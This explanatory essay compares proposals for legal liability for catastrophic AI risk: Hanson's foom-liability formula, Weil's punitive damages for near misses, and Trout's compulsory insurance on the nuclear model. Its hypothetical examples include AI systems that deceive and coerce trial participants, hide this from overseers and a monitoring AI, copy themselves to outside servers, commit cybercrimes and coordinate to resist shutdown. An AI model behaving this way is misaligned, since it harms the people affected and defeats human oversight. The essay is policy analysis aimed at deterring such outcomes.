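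Legislators could fix much of this by choosing a smaller *M* and a larger *F*, which would shift liability away from everyday mistakes and towards events that look like foom. With *M* at $10,000 and *F* at 8, a nearly harmless accident would cost $640,000 if it met two conditions and about $168 billion if it met all eight. With the original values of $10 million and 2, the same accidents would cost $40 million and $2.56 billion. Legislators could also leave out conditions that almost every system meets.

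### Proving the conditions

Weil told AXRP that Hanson used a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would limit them much. He finds the formula fairly arbitrary and points out that several conditions are matters of degree. For example, a model that helps to write some of its successor's code is partly improving itself, but *N* must either rise by one or stay the same. He also isn't convinced that all the conditions deserve equal weight. If *F* is 2, copying a file without permission doubles the damages, just as fighting the owners for control does.

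Some conditions would be very hard to prove. To show that a system's values changed greatly, a victim would need a reliable account of its values before and after, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. To show intentional deception, the victim would have to rule out an ordinary error. The developer could also concede that a condition was present and still argue that it had not contributed to the harm. The monitoring condition requires the court to decide how carefully a reasonable owner would have watched the system, which is the question strict liability was supposed to remove. The answer affects only the amount of damages, so a developer that monitored its system perfectly would still be liable.

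The parties could also fight over what counts as one accident. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined an agent, or several agents working together, causing related harms in Los Angeles and Seattle. Suppose five conditions contributed to $50 million of harm in total. If the court treats this as one accident, with *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, the developer owes $1.92 billion. If the developer persuades the court that there were two accidents, one with $30 million of harm and three conditions and the other with $20 million and two conditions, it owes $320 million for the first and $120 million for the second. The total falls by more than three quarters, although the harm is the same. The commenter feared that sophisticated agents would learn to spread their violations among themselves, which could make them harder to shut down.

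Weil does see value in a formula, and he offers one that tries to track the size of the risk the developer took, though its variables are harder to estimate. On AXRP, Filan suggested as a compromise that experts spend a year designing a simple rule that would approximate Weil's formula and leave juries little to decide. Weil thought such a rule would be very useful, but that nobody could design one yet. He also thinks judges are unlikely to impose a formula on juries without legislation. A legislature could write one into a statute and amend it later.

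One reader proposed two changes that would give insurers and auditors a larger role. The penalty would fall by half if an outside auditor had checked the system's safety, and the developer would always pay 20 per cent of the damages itself but could insure the rest. With *F* at 2, an audit would reduce the penalty as much as disproving one condition. In the $1.92 billion case, a developer without an audit would have to pay $384 million itself, without insurance, which should limit moral hazard.

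### Liability for harms, not risks

A LessWrong commenter made the more basic objection under McCluskey's post that liability is for harms, not risks. Nobody could sue over extinction, because everyone with a right to sue would be dead. The commenter could also think of no field where people owe damages for an accident that nearly happened. Governments sometimes charge for risky conduct, but through fines and regulation, and it seemed simpler to the commenter to have them forbid the conduct directly.

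Another reader replied that Hanson wants to charge for accidents that did hurt someone, though far fewer people than extinction would. For example, an owner might let a system send emails unsupervised, which could lead to a wave of fraud. The same carelessness could help a system bring about a pandemic. The fraud victims would have an ordinary legal claim, and Hanson's formula would increase the damages. This reply made the commenter's objection much weaker, because courts already award punitive damages on top of compensation and Hanson would give them another reason to do so.

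This answer works for fraud, but it leaves out some of the most alarming near misses. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been copying itself to outside servers and planning to attack a military network, and shuts it down before it hurts anyone. The model was certainly an agent, and it may have deceived its owners and fought them for control, so *N* could be five or six. But there is no victim, so under Hanson's definition nobody can sue. A commenter on Overcoming Bias who raised a case of this kind asked who the developer would be liable to. If catastrophes are likely to begin inside laboratories, developers would pay when a clumsy agent inconveniences a government department, but not for the failures that best predict foom.

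A fine payable to the state would cover a failed attempt at world conquest that did no clear harm to innocent people. McCluskey guessed at a penalty of roughly $10 billion for such an attempt. But an official would have to discover the event and decide how serious it was, which would bring back part of the regulation that liability was meant to replace.

Another commenter doubted that the penalties would change what developers do. A developer that saw a near miss as strong evidence that its next model would kill everyone would already have a better reason to stop than a lawsuit. The rule therefore has to work on developers who don't see it that way, and they will say the legislature is punishing them for other people's fears. The commenter preferred a bet between those who fear a catastrophe and those who don't. The two sides would agree now on which events would trigger tighter restrictions,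 and people who expected no trouble would think they were giving up little.

That proposal accounts for the disagreement better than the objection does, because developers can disagree about foom and still respond to a financial charge. A company that thinks extinction is impossible may acknowledge that its agents sometimes lie or break into websites, and it would work hard to stop them if each accident cost it $1.92 billion.

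### The incentive to hide

A developer can lower its expected bill by having fewer near misses or by hiding them. Suppose it has just had an accident for which it would owe $1.92 billion, and there is an even chance that the victims will find out what caused their losses. If deleting some logs would cut that chance to one in ten, it would save the company an expected $768 million. The damages multiplier raises the value of concealment in the same proportion as the value of prevention.

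One reply on Overcoming Bias argued that developers would still try to prevent near misses they might be able to hide, because they can't tell beforehand which ones will come to light. That uncertainty does give developers a reason to take precautions, but it gives them no reason to disclose a near miss after it happens.

The Medicare breach shows how foom liability could reward silence. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI. Information Age reports that the company emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs on 10 September, and that staff did not see the message until the next day. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. The later statement reported by Gibson listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The first account may have been incomplete.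 But under foom liability, the detail about retrieved credentials would have helped the government prove theft, and sending the email could have cost OpenAI between $20 million and $160 million with *F* at 2. OpenAI did report the breach, though slowly, but it did not face that liability.

Some of Hanson's readers suggested ways to reward people who reveal near misses. One proposed that an employee could bet against the company's shares and then leak the information. Another preferred a different Hanson proposal, fine-insured bounties, in which private investigators earn a bounty for proving an offence and the offender's insurer pays the fine. That would give outsiders a strong reason to look for evidence, though they would still need access to what happens inside a laboratory.

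A legal duty to report would be more direct. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes how the Australian government in November accepted its review's recommendation to consider making AI safety reports compulsory within a set time. Foom liability would probably need such a duty, with a penalty for concealment that outweighs what a developer could save by keeping quiet. A discount for developers that report their own accidents quickly would also help.

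### Who sets the price, and who receives it

Hanson deliberately leaves *M* and *F* open, hoping that people who agree on the general idea can then argue only about the numbers. That's a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but the policy's effect depends heavily on them. An accident that met all eight conditions would cost the developer about twice as much as one that met none if *F* were 1.1, and 65,536 times as much if *F* were 4. At the higher value, the rule could amount to a ban on developers who couldn't buy the insurance.

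A high *F* also creates a judgment-proof problem. With $60 million for *M* and *H* together and *F* at 4, meeting five conditions would cost a developer $61 billion, and meeting six would cost $246 billion. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for five, but the sixth would bankrupt it. The seventh and eighth would add nothing to what it paid, even though an accident that met them would be closer to catastrophe. Insurance could restore the incentive only if a large enough policy were available, and on Weil's figures the largest policies now cover about $10 billion. That would not cover all eight conditions even with *F* at 2.

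Governments would also have to enforce the rule across borders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hanson calls the "top foom doomer", thought it might help if they enforced it worldwide.

In June 2024, Hanson added a note to his Overcoming Bias post saying that the people harmed should receive "not much more than D", with the rest going to a much more diffuse recipient. He probably meant *H*, the victims' actual loss, because *D* is the whole award and would leave nothing for anyone else. If so, victims who lost $50 million in the $1.92 billion case would receive a little over $50 million, and something like the public treasury would get the remaining $1.87 billion or so. The developer would face the same deterrent, and nobody would have a reason to welcome or stage an accident for the award.

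But those victims would have little reason to prove more than the first condition, since almost all the extra money would go to someone else. They might settle for $100 million, twice their loss but only about a twentieth of what the developer should pay. The rule would work only if whoever was owed the rest could join the lawsuit and refuse a low settlement.

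## Weil's punitive damages for harms no one could compensate

Weil also wants to charge developers for near misses, but his plan relies on an estimate of the danger rather than a checklist like Hanson's. After a near miss, the jury would estimate how likely a catastrophe had been and how much harm it would have caused. The developer would owe that expected loss as punitive damages. Weil explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that the aim is to "pull forward" liability that no court could collect after the catastrophe itself.

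Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the people in charge and from a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. In Weil's figures, 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

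The developer pays so much because it was lucky that the harm wasn't worse. Perhaps the system's only goal was to finish this one trial, or it planned over too short a period to wait for a better opportunity. But the people who deployed it presumably thought it was safe, and had no good reason to be confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

### The formula and elasticity

Weil gives his formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

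*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff, meaning one person who sues.
- *N* is the expected cost of the harms too large to compensate. (In Hanson's formula, *N* is the number of conditions met.)
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
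- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity here means how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.

Suppose the clinical trial caused $5 million of harm to each of two groups of patients. The system deceived the first group, and precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1. The second group got the wrong dose because of a simple software bug, and precautions against such bugs have an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. If *N* is $2 billion, the developer pays the deceived patients $1.67 billion in total and the others $333 million, because preventing the first group's injury would have done more to prevent a catastrophe.

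Weil designed the formula to reward developers for reducing the total danger. A developer that made a catastrophe less likely would owe less, even if it caused just as many small harms. If it instead prevented only small harms, it would pay less compensation but still expect to owe the same punitive damages, unless it eliminated all the small harms.

### How common near misses have to be

The invented developer worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It refuses to spend $3 billion a year on a precaution that would halve that chance, because the precaution would save it only $0.5 billion. The developer might also have a 10 per cent chance each year of a near miss, which the same precaution would halve. If a court charged it $50 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the precaution would save it an expected $2.5 billion in damages as well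 as the original $0.5 billion, just enough to cover the cost.

If the chance of a near miss were only 1 per cent a year, the award would have to be $500 billion to have the same effect, but the firm has only $100 billion. An award of that whole amount would make the precaution worth buying only if the chance of a near miss were at least 5 per cent a year, five times the chance of the disaster.

Weil did a similar calculation in *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He imagined a catastrophe costing $10 trillion and assumed that $1 trillion was the most anyone could insure. Near misses would then have to be ten times as likely as the catastrophe for the developer to bear the catastrophe's full expected cost. He added that a lower ratio might be enough if the precautions were cheap, which is why five times is enough for the invented firm. But the largest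 policies he knows of cover only $10 billion. If a developer could pay no more than that, near misses would have to be a thousand times as likely as the catastrophe.

These calculations also require larger awards than the one in the clinical trial, where the jury charged the developer the expected loss of $2 billion after a near miss. If the near miss had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the developer would pay an average of $200 million for a risk that cost society $2 billion. To close the gap, the court would have to divide the $2 billion by the chance of a near miss and award $20 billion, much as the damages multiplier divides by the chance of being held liable.

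Weil's formula can produce either figure, depending on the meaning of *CT*. If *CT* is the harm a well-informed person would have expected beforehand, a one-in-ten chance of $10 million in harm makes it $1 million. The patients' actual losses are ten times that, so the award is ten times *N*. But *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* also treats *CT* as the compensable harm the system actually caused, which makes the award equal to *N*. For the invented firm with a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the first reading gives an award of $100 billion and the second gives $10 billion, which is too little to make the firm buy the precaution.

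### No warning, or warnings that firms suppress

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that his method would not work for catastrophes that come without near misses. On Cognitive Revolution, he proposed as a backstop that the regulator setting developers' insurance requirements could also ask a court to forbid a model's training or release, or to impose other conditions, if near misses were too unlikely or the risk was too large. He gave the example of a system with a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He expected such powers to be very hard to pass into law and was not optimistic about a world that needed them. For a fast, silent foom, Weil would therefore have to rely on the kind of prohibition that liability was supposed to replace.

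Firms might also suppress near misses. Suppose the hypothetical developer could spend $1 billion a year on filters that catch its model's more obvious misbehaviour. The filters would cut the chance of a near miss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but leave the chance of disaster unchanged. If each near miss costs the firm $50 billion, the filters save it $4.5 billion a year in expected damages. The real precaution costs three times as much as the filters and saves only $3 billion.

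The larger version of Weil's award rises as near misses become less likely, which should prevent this as long as the firm can pay. If the chance of a near miss were 1 per cent, the award would be $1 trillion, and the firm could pay only a tenth of that. Its expected payments for near misses would fall from $10 billion a year to $1 billion, even though the world would be no safer.

Weil acknowledged this problem in an online reply to a reader and proposed giving elasticity heavy weight. Punitive damages would then be available only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This would stop rewarding firms for suppressing warnings, but it would weaken the deterrent. If filters were the cheapest way to prevent near misses, the elasticity would be close to zero and the developer would owe almost nothing for the catastrophic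 risk.

His published formula doesn't do this either. Elasticity determines how the plaintiffs share the award but doesn't change the total. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.1, the average would also be 0.1, the two terms would cancel out, and the developer would still owe all of *N*.

Much therefore depends on whether the same precautions work against both kinds of harm. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that they largely do. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment, and closer monitoring of what agents do. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to which weakened safeguards and failed containment contributed. The worst scenarios would involve the same failures. The argument is persuasive for containment, because a system that can't leave its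 test environment can't do small or large harm outside it. It is less persuasive for training a model to stop lying, because the training might only teach the model to lie more carefully.

### What the jury would have to estimate

To estimate *N*, Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would test how likely the system was to be capable of it, and how likely it was to do it if it could. Suppose tests gave a 2 per cent chance that a model could create a pandemic virus, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would do so if it could. If the pandemic would cost $10 trillion, this risk would add $200 million to *N*. The sum over the listed catastrophes is a lower bound on *N*, because there may be others that nobody tested for.

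Juries would have to avoid hindsight. In Weil's plan, *N* is the risk a reasonable person would have seen when the developer trained or deployed the system, given the information the developer had or should have had. The accident can help evaluators choose which catastrophes to study, but it should not change their probability estimates. An accident makes it more likely that the system was misaligned, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the company will probably withdraw it.

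This rule gives up some of the advantage juries have in deciding after a system has failed. Weil told AXRP that the failure can still show what the developer knew or should have known. Experts can also run new tests on the system after the accident.

The estimate would still be very uncertain. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, asked Weil what the clinical trial was a near miss for. Weil replied that it depended on what the system could do. A system with few dangerous abilities might have posed little risk, but one that could have seized resources or built a bioweapon, and whose goal happened to be only the results of a six-month trial, would have posed far more. He accepted that punitive damages lose some of the usual appeal of liability, because the developer pays for an estimated risk as well as for the actual harm.

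Weil isn't very worried about jury errors. He told AXRP that juries' estimates can be noisy as long as they are not systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. But that holds only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose juries were equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion for the same near miss, when the right amount was $100 billion. The average award would be right, but a firm worth $100 billion could pay only $100 billion of the larger award, so it would pay $60 billion on average.

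A jury would have much less to decide under Hanson's rule. Suppose the jury in the clinical trial case found that three of his conditions contributed to the harm: the system was agentic, capable of a wide range of tasks, and intentionally deceptive. With *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, the developer would owe $160 million, whether the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe had been one in 500 or one in a million. Under Weil's plan, the punitive damages would be $2 billion in the first case and $1 million in the second, so the experts on each side could be arguing over a 2,000-fold difference in damages.

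The two approaches would use some of the same evidence. Weil thinks evaluators should look for deception, resistance to shutdown, a wide range of abilities and the capacity for self-modification, all of which resemble conditions on Hanson's list. But in Hanson's rule each condition has a fixed effect on the damages, while a jury using Weil's formula could decide how much weight to give each sign of danger.

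Hanson wanted a policy that people could support without agreeing on the odds of catastrophe, but under Weil's plan every jury would have to consider those odds. Weil answers that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even if nobody states it. This is true of Hanson's plan too, since legislators who choose *F* are deciding how seriously to take foom. But they would decide only once, and developers would know *F* before they trained a model.

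Like Hanson's rule, Weil's plan could deter a developer that thought extinction was impossible, unless the developer also thought near misses were unlikely or expected juries to share its view of extinction.

### Strict liability and insurance that grows with capabilities

A jury could award punitive damages only if the developer was first liable for the small harm. Weil expects negligence claims to fail here because courts take a narrow view of what care requires. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts may ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. In an AI case, he told Cognitive Revolution, they would probably ask whether an existing technique would have prevented the injury. There may be no such technique if nobody knows how to make the system safe, and courts would be unlikely to ask whether the developer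 should have trained it at all.

Product liability law would not help much, partly because courts often treat software as a service, which that law does not cover. Even when it does apply, the victim of a badly designed product usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Weil therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would bring strict liability. He thinks they could do this without radically changing existing law, though he doesn't expect them to by default.

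In 2025 Weil worked on strict liability bills with two state legislators, Alex Bores in New York and Victoria Gu in Rhode Island. The bills would make the original developer of an AI system liable, however careful it had been, if the system did something for which a human could be sued and neither the user nor any company in between had intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it. They would create no new liability for deliberate misuse. Weil thought it was easier to defend making a company pay when its system does something the user never intended. Developers would have a defence if a system doing a human's job, such as driving, met the standard of care expected of a human. Weil did not expect either bill to pass that year.

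His third proposal is compulsory insurance, with minimum coverage that rises with a system's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could also meet the requirement by persuading investors to put up the money. But insurance needs to be paired with liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the group that insurance alone would probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

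The amount of insurance available would also determine which harms counted towards *N*. Weil told AXRP that courts should start with a low limit on what is insurable. If a developer proved that it could buy $100 billion of insurance, compensatory damages would deal with harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would reflect only the risk of larger harms. More insurance would allow larger awards. The invented firm with a 1 per cent chance of a near miss could pay the necessary $500 billion if it had $400 billion of insurance, but a policy that size would be about forty times the largest Weil knows of.

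Weil has kept these three parts together. He was due to present them again in February 2026 at a Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). In his July article, which gave more attention to insurance, he wrote that insurers would price reasonably likely harms well, but that extreme risks would hardly affect the premium because an insurer could not pay for such a catastrophe either. He still wanted punitive damages for near misses as one way to deal with those risks.

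### Malice, ratios and the value of a life

Such awards are hard to win under American law because victims must prove malice or recklessness, which Weil doubts they could do in most AI cases. On AXRP, he described recklessness as roughly conduct that even a normal unreasonable person would have avoided. A developer that followed every accepted safety practice and still released a dangerous system would fall far short of recklessness.

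Weil replies that the requirement makes little sense if punitive damages exist to deter. Whether a company is careful or malicious, compensation can be too small to deter it, for example when the worst harm is too large to pay for. Legislatures and state courts have the power to drop the requirement. But Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument in 1998 that courts have not adopted, and Weil told AXRP that he did not expect courts to follow his advice either. Some judges and scholars also see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, and on that view it seems wrong to impose them on a company that did nothing malicious.

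The constitutional right to due process is a separate obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy it. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but the Supreme Court would still have to accept this ratio, even if a statute gave companies fair notice.

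A quirk in wrongful death law could also make *N* far too small. In almost every American state, neither the estate nor the family can sue for the value of the victim's life to the victim. The estate can claim only for losses before death, such as hospital bills, and relatives only for what they lost themselves. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no hospital bills and no surviving relatives. Weil told AXRP that a strictly logical court would therefore put the damages for human extinction at zero. He doesn't think a court that accepted the rest of his argument would do this, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

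Because courts are unlikely to make all these changes, Weil relies mostly on legislatures, which could also act before the first serious accident. He admits that the record is discouraging, since American legislatures have nearly always limited liability when they changed tort law. He hopes that politicians will at some point consider bans or pauses so seriously that making companies pay for their risks looks moderate by comparison. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) still called for changes that would make companies answer for catastrophic risks.

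### Trout's four objections

Trout also takes catastrophe seriously, but rejects Weil's punitive damages in favour of a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers for their risks in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), on which Weil gave feedback, presents four reasons.

Trout first objects that the awards would be unprecedented, might violate due process, and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Weil agrees with much of this, and told AXRP that it would be odd to change the rules on punitive damages for AI alone. But he expects the change to have little effect outside AI, because regulation already displaces lawsuits in many other fields where catastrophes are possible, such as nuclear power.

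Trout also doubts that courts will find enough small harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks. This is the same problem of too few near misses, which Weil has conceded could defeat his plan. His 2026 argument about shared precautions gives a reason to think that preventing small accidents would make large ones less likely, but not that small accidents will be common enough to produce the necessary awards.

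The third objection is that courts' estimates would be improvised, vary widely and leave out much of the available information. Weil's reply about noisy juries is weak when awards come close to everything the developer has. His better reply is that Trout's scheme needs an estimate of the same danger. Trout would get it by surveying experts regularly, perhaps every year, and paying them in a way that rewards honest answers. That would probably produce more consistent figures than separate juries, but the experts would have to judge systems that had not yet failed.

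Finally, Trout argues that developers would learn very little from punitive damages about which risks to reduce, and that good lawyers might be a safer investment than safety measures. Suppose the invented firm faced a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion award, and $1 billion of legal work would halve the award. It would pay the lawyers only after a near miss, so it would expect to spend $100 million a year on them and save $5 billion. The real precaution costs $3 billion every year, whether or not there is a near miss.

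Compulsory insurance would partly answer this objection. An insurer could quote a price before deployment and offer discounts for particular precautions, so the developer would not have to guess what a future jury might think. Near-miss awards would also give the insurer a reason to care about catastrophes too large for it to cover. But the insurer would consider only the part of an award it had to pay, so if a policy covered $10 billion, the other $90 billion of a $100 billion award would not affect the premium.

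## Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model, with the state as last insurer

Nuclear power had a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. A reactor accident could do more harm than an electricity company could pay for, and private insurers would not cover the risk. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor operators liable for accidents, requires them to buy insurance, and caps the damages they can owe. Trout wants a similar law for AI. He has also proposed that the government charge developers in advance for disasters that no insurer could cover.

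### The Price-Anderson Act

Reactor owners must accept all liability for the damages that courts award to the public after a nuclear accident. If the accident releases a lot of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. The money to pay victims comes in layers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
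| Primary insurance | Private insurers | First $500 million |
| Shared layer | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | Next $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | Not fixed |

Each site must carry as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. The only seller, American Nuclear Insurers, is a pool of insurance companies that treats that sum as a lifetime limit for each site. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its cover in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

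Owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident exhausts the primary insurance. They then split the remaining cost equally, whichever reactor failed. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so it could take over six years for victims to receive all the money. The operator owes nothing above the liability cap. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act specifies no source for the money.

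The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the primary layer. No American accident has reached the shared layer. The plant's operator received another $300 million under its property insurance, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

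### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap is a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against its worst accidents. One of them, Thomas Firey of the libertarian Cato Institute, counts the Act among the "other breaks" that governments have given nuclear power in addition to money (*Trump Sweetens the Nuclear Energy Pot, But Will Anyone Play?*, 2026).

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, shows how far damage can exceed a liability cap. Media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would draw on the shared layer separately. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

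Supporters reply that victims have a guaranteed source of money and may get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to taxpayers. The industry also says nobody would build another American reactor without the liability cap. Three Mile Island supports the claim about speed. But the low cost to taxpayers so far is weak evidence about the cost of the cap, because no accident has caused damages close to it.

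The Act also weakens deterrence below the cap. Suppose a company with one reactor caused $16.3 billion of harm. It would pay $165.9 million, or about 1 per cent, and other reactor owners, who had done nothing wrong, would pay most of the rest. The company would still have strong reasons to be careful, since it would probably lose its reactor and might lose its licence, but liability to the public would add little to those reasons.

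In principle, sharing the cost gives owners a reason to watch one another. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners did not regulate themselves effectively until after Three Mile Island. He suspects that a charge that comes only after a disaster is too easy to ignore, and prefers premiums paid in advance.

The government once covered large reactors itself and charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power. Trout points out that this encouraged operators to build smaller reactors but not to run them more safely. The government later moved more of the risk onto the owners, though it still insures some nuclear activities. For a reactor of less than 100 megawatts, it would pay for harm above the required private insurance, up to a total of $560 million. It also covers the companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per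 accident. Those companies pay no damages, so the law relies on fines and criminal penalties to make them careful.

### Critical AI Occurrences

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts this system to developers of the most capable AI models. These developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or whether they involve a biological or nuclear threat or damage critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Unlike Hanson and Weil, Trout doesn't add punitive damages for near misses.

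Liability would be strict, and it would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that used the model. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent an accident at the lowest cost, especially when the system acts on its own and its users know little about how it works. This is Cowen's principle about the zoo and the lion. Exclusive liability would also make cover easier to find, because insurers would not have to set money aside for several defendants in the same accident. The drawback is that a business that used a model recklessly would have less to fear from victims.

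Trout would cap the developer's liability too. A company's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a cap well above that wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance. He thinks premiums would be unaffordable without a cap. He also expects that raising the cap much beyond, say, $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care.

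The invented $100 billion firm is a counterexample. It could halve its 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by spending $3 billion a year. With a cap of $200 billion and enough insurance to reach it, the precaution would reduce the expected payout by only $1 billion a year, so the firm would still not buy it. The cap would have to be at least $600 billion for the precaution to be worth its price. Trout may be right about many real precautions, since developers will probably buy the cheapest first. But reducing developers' activity isn't always bad, since some activities cause more expected harm than they earn.

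### When insurance makes firms more careful

In a December 2025 framework, Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He calls the resulting reduction in harm a "net regulatory effect". Insurance can have this effect only if companies take too little care without it, so he looks for situations in which they do.

Trout sees little need for insurance when accidents are common and the victims are a company's own customers. A developer whose chatbot keeps giving customers bad advice will lose business, so it already has a reason to fix the problem. The case for insurance is strongest when accidents are rare and enormous and hurt outsiders. His example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. No customer would be using the model, and years without such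 an accident could make its developer overconfident.

How much insurers would then do to prevent accidents depends on how they expect to make money. When they enter a new market, they often sell small policies and wait to see what goes wrong. They can't do this with catastrophes, because the first accident might bankrupt them, so they have to study beforehand how an accident could happen, inspect the customer and insist on precautions. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get much more of this scrutiny than smaller ones.

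Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. In Trout's review, insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful and at best helped a little. Insurance for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

Insurers can also reduce their losses by helping customers avoid liability. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. This is one reason *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) favours strict liability, under which hiding carelessness is less useful. The paper gives the example of American workplace accidents. States made employers clearly responsible for them in the 1910s,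 insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout acknowledges that better technology must also have contributed.

His main example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its customers, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and share good practice.

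In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers were roughly right and the government had greatly underestimated the risk. Insurers did far worse with terrorism, because they had barely considered an attack like that of 11 September 2001. After losing $32.5 billion, many of them limited their cover or left the market. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought about, even with little data, but not one that nobody has noticed. He therefore wants governments and insurers to run exercises in which they imagine new kinds of AI disaster. Such an exercise would be useful for foom, which insurers could otherwise easily overlook.

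The nuclear record gives weaker support for replacing licences with insurance. The operator at Three Mile Island had liability insurance before the accident. Trout acknowledges this, and takes it as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers owned by outside investors. The industry's inspectors also relied on the regulator's power. The Institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by sharing its unheeded warnings with the board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could revoke the plant's licence. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement since 1979 came from insurance, and Trout himself presents insurance as an addition to regulation.

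### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout thinks a government that made every AI company buy insurance would get very little of this kind of supervision. In his example, a broad mandate requires many developers and businesses to hold about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers would compete for customers, put little work into each policy and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest companies would buy their policies from "captives", insurers that they own, that cover only them and that have little reason to refuse them.

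He prefers a narrow mandate that covers only a handful of the most advanced developers and only certain catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. It could not use a captive insurer, and the policy could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.

Hardly anyone would sell such a policy today. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

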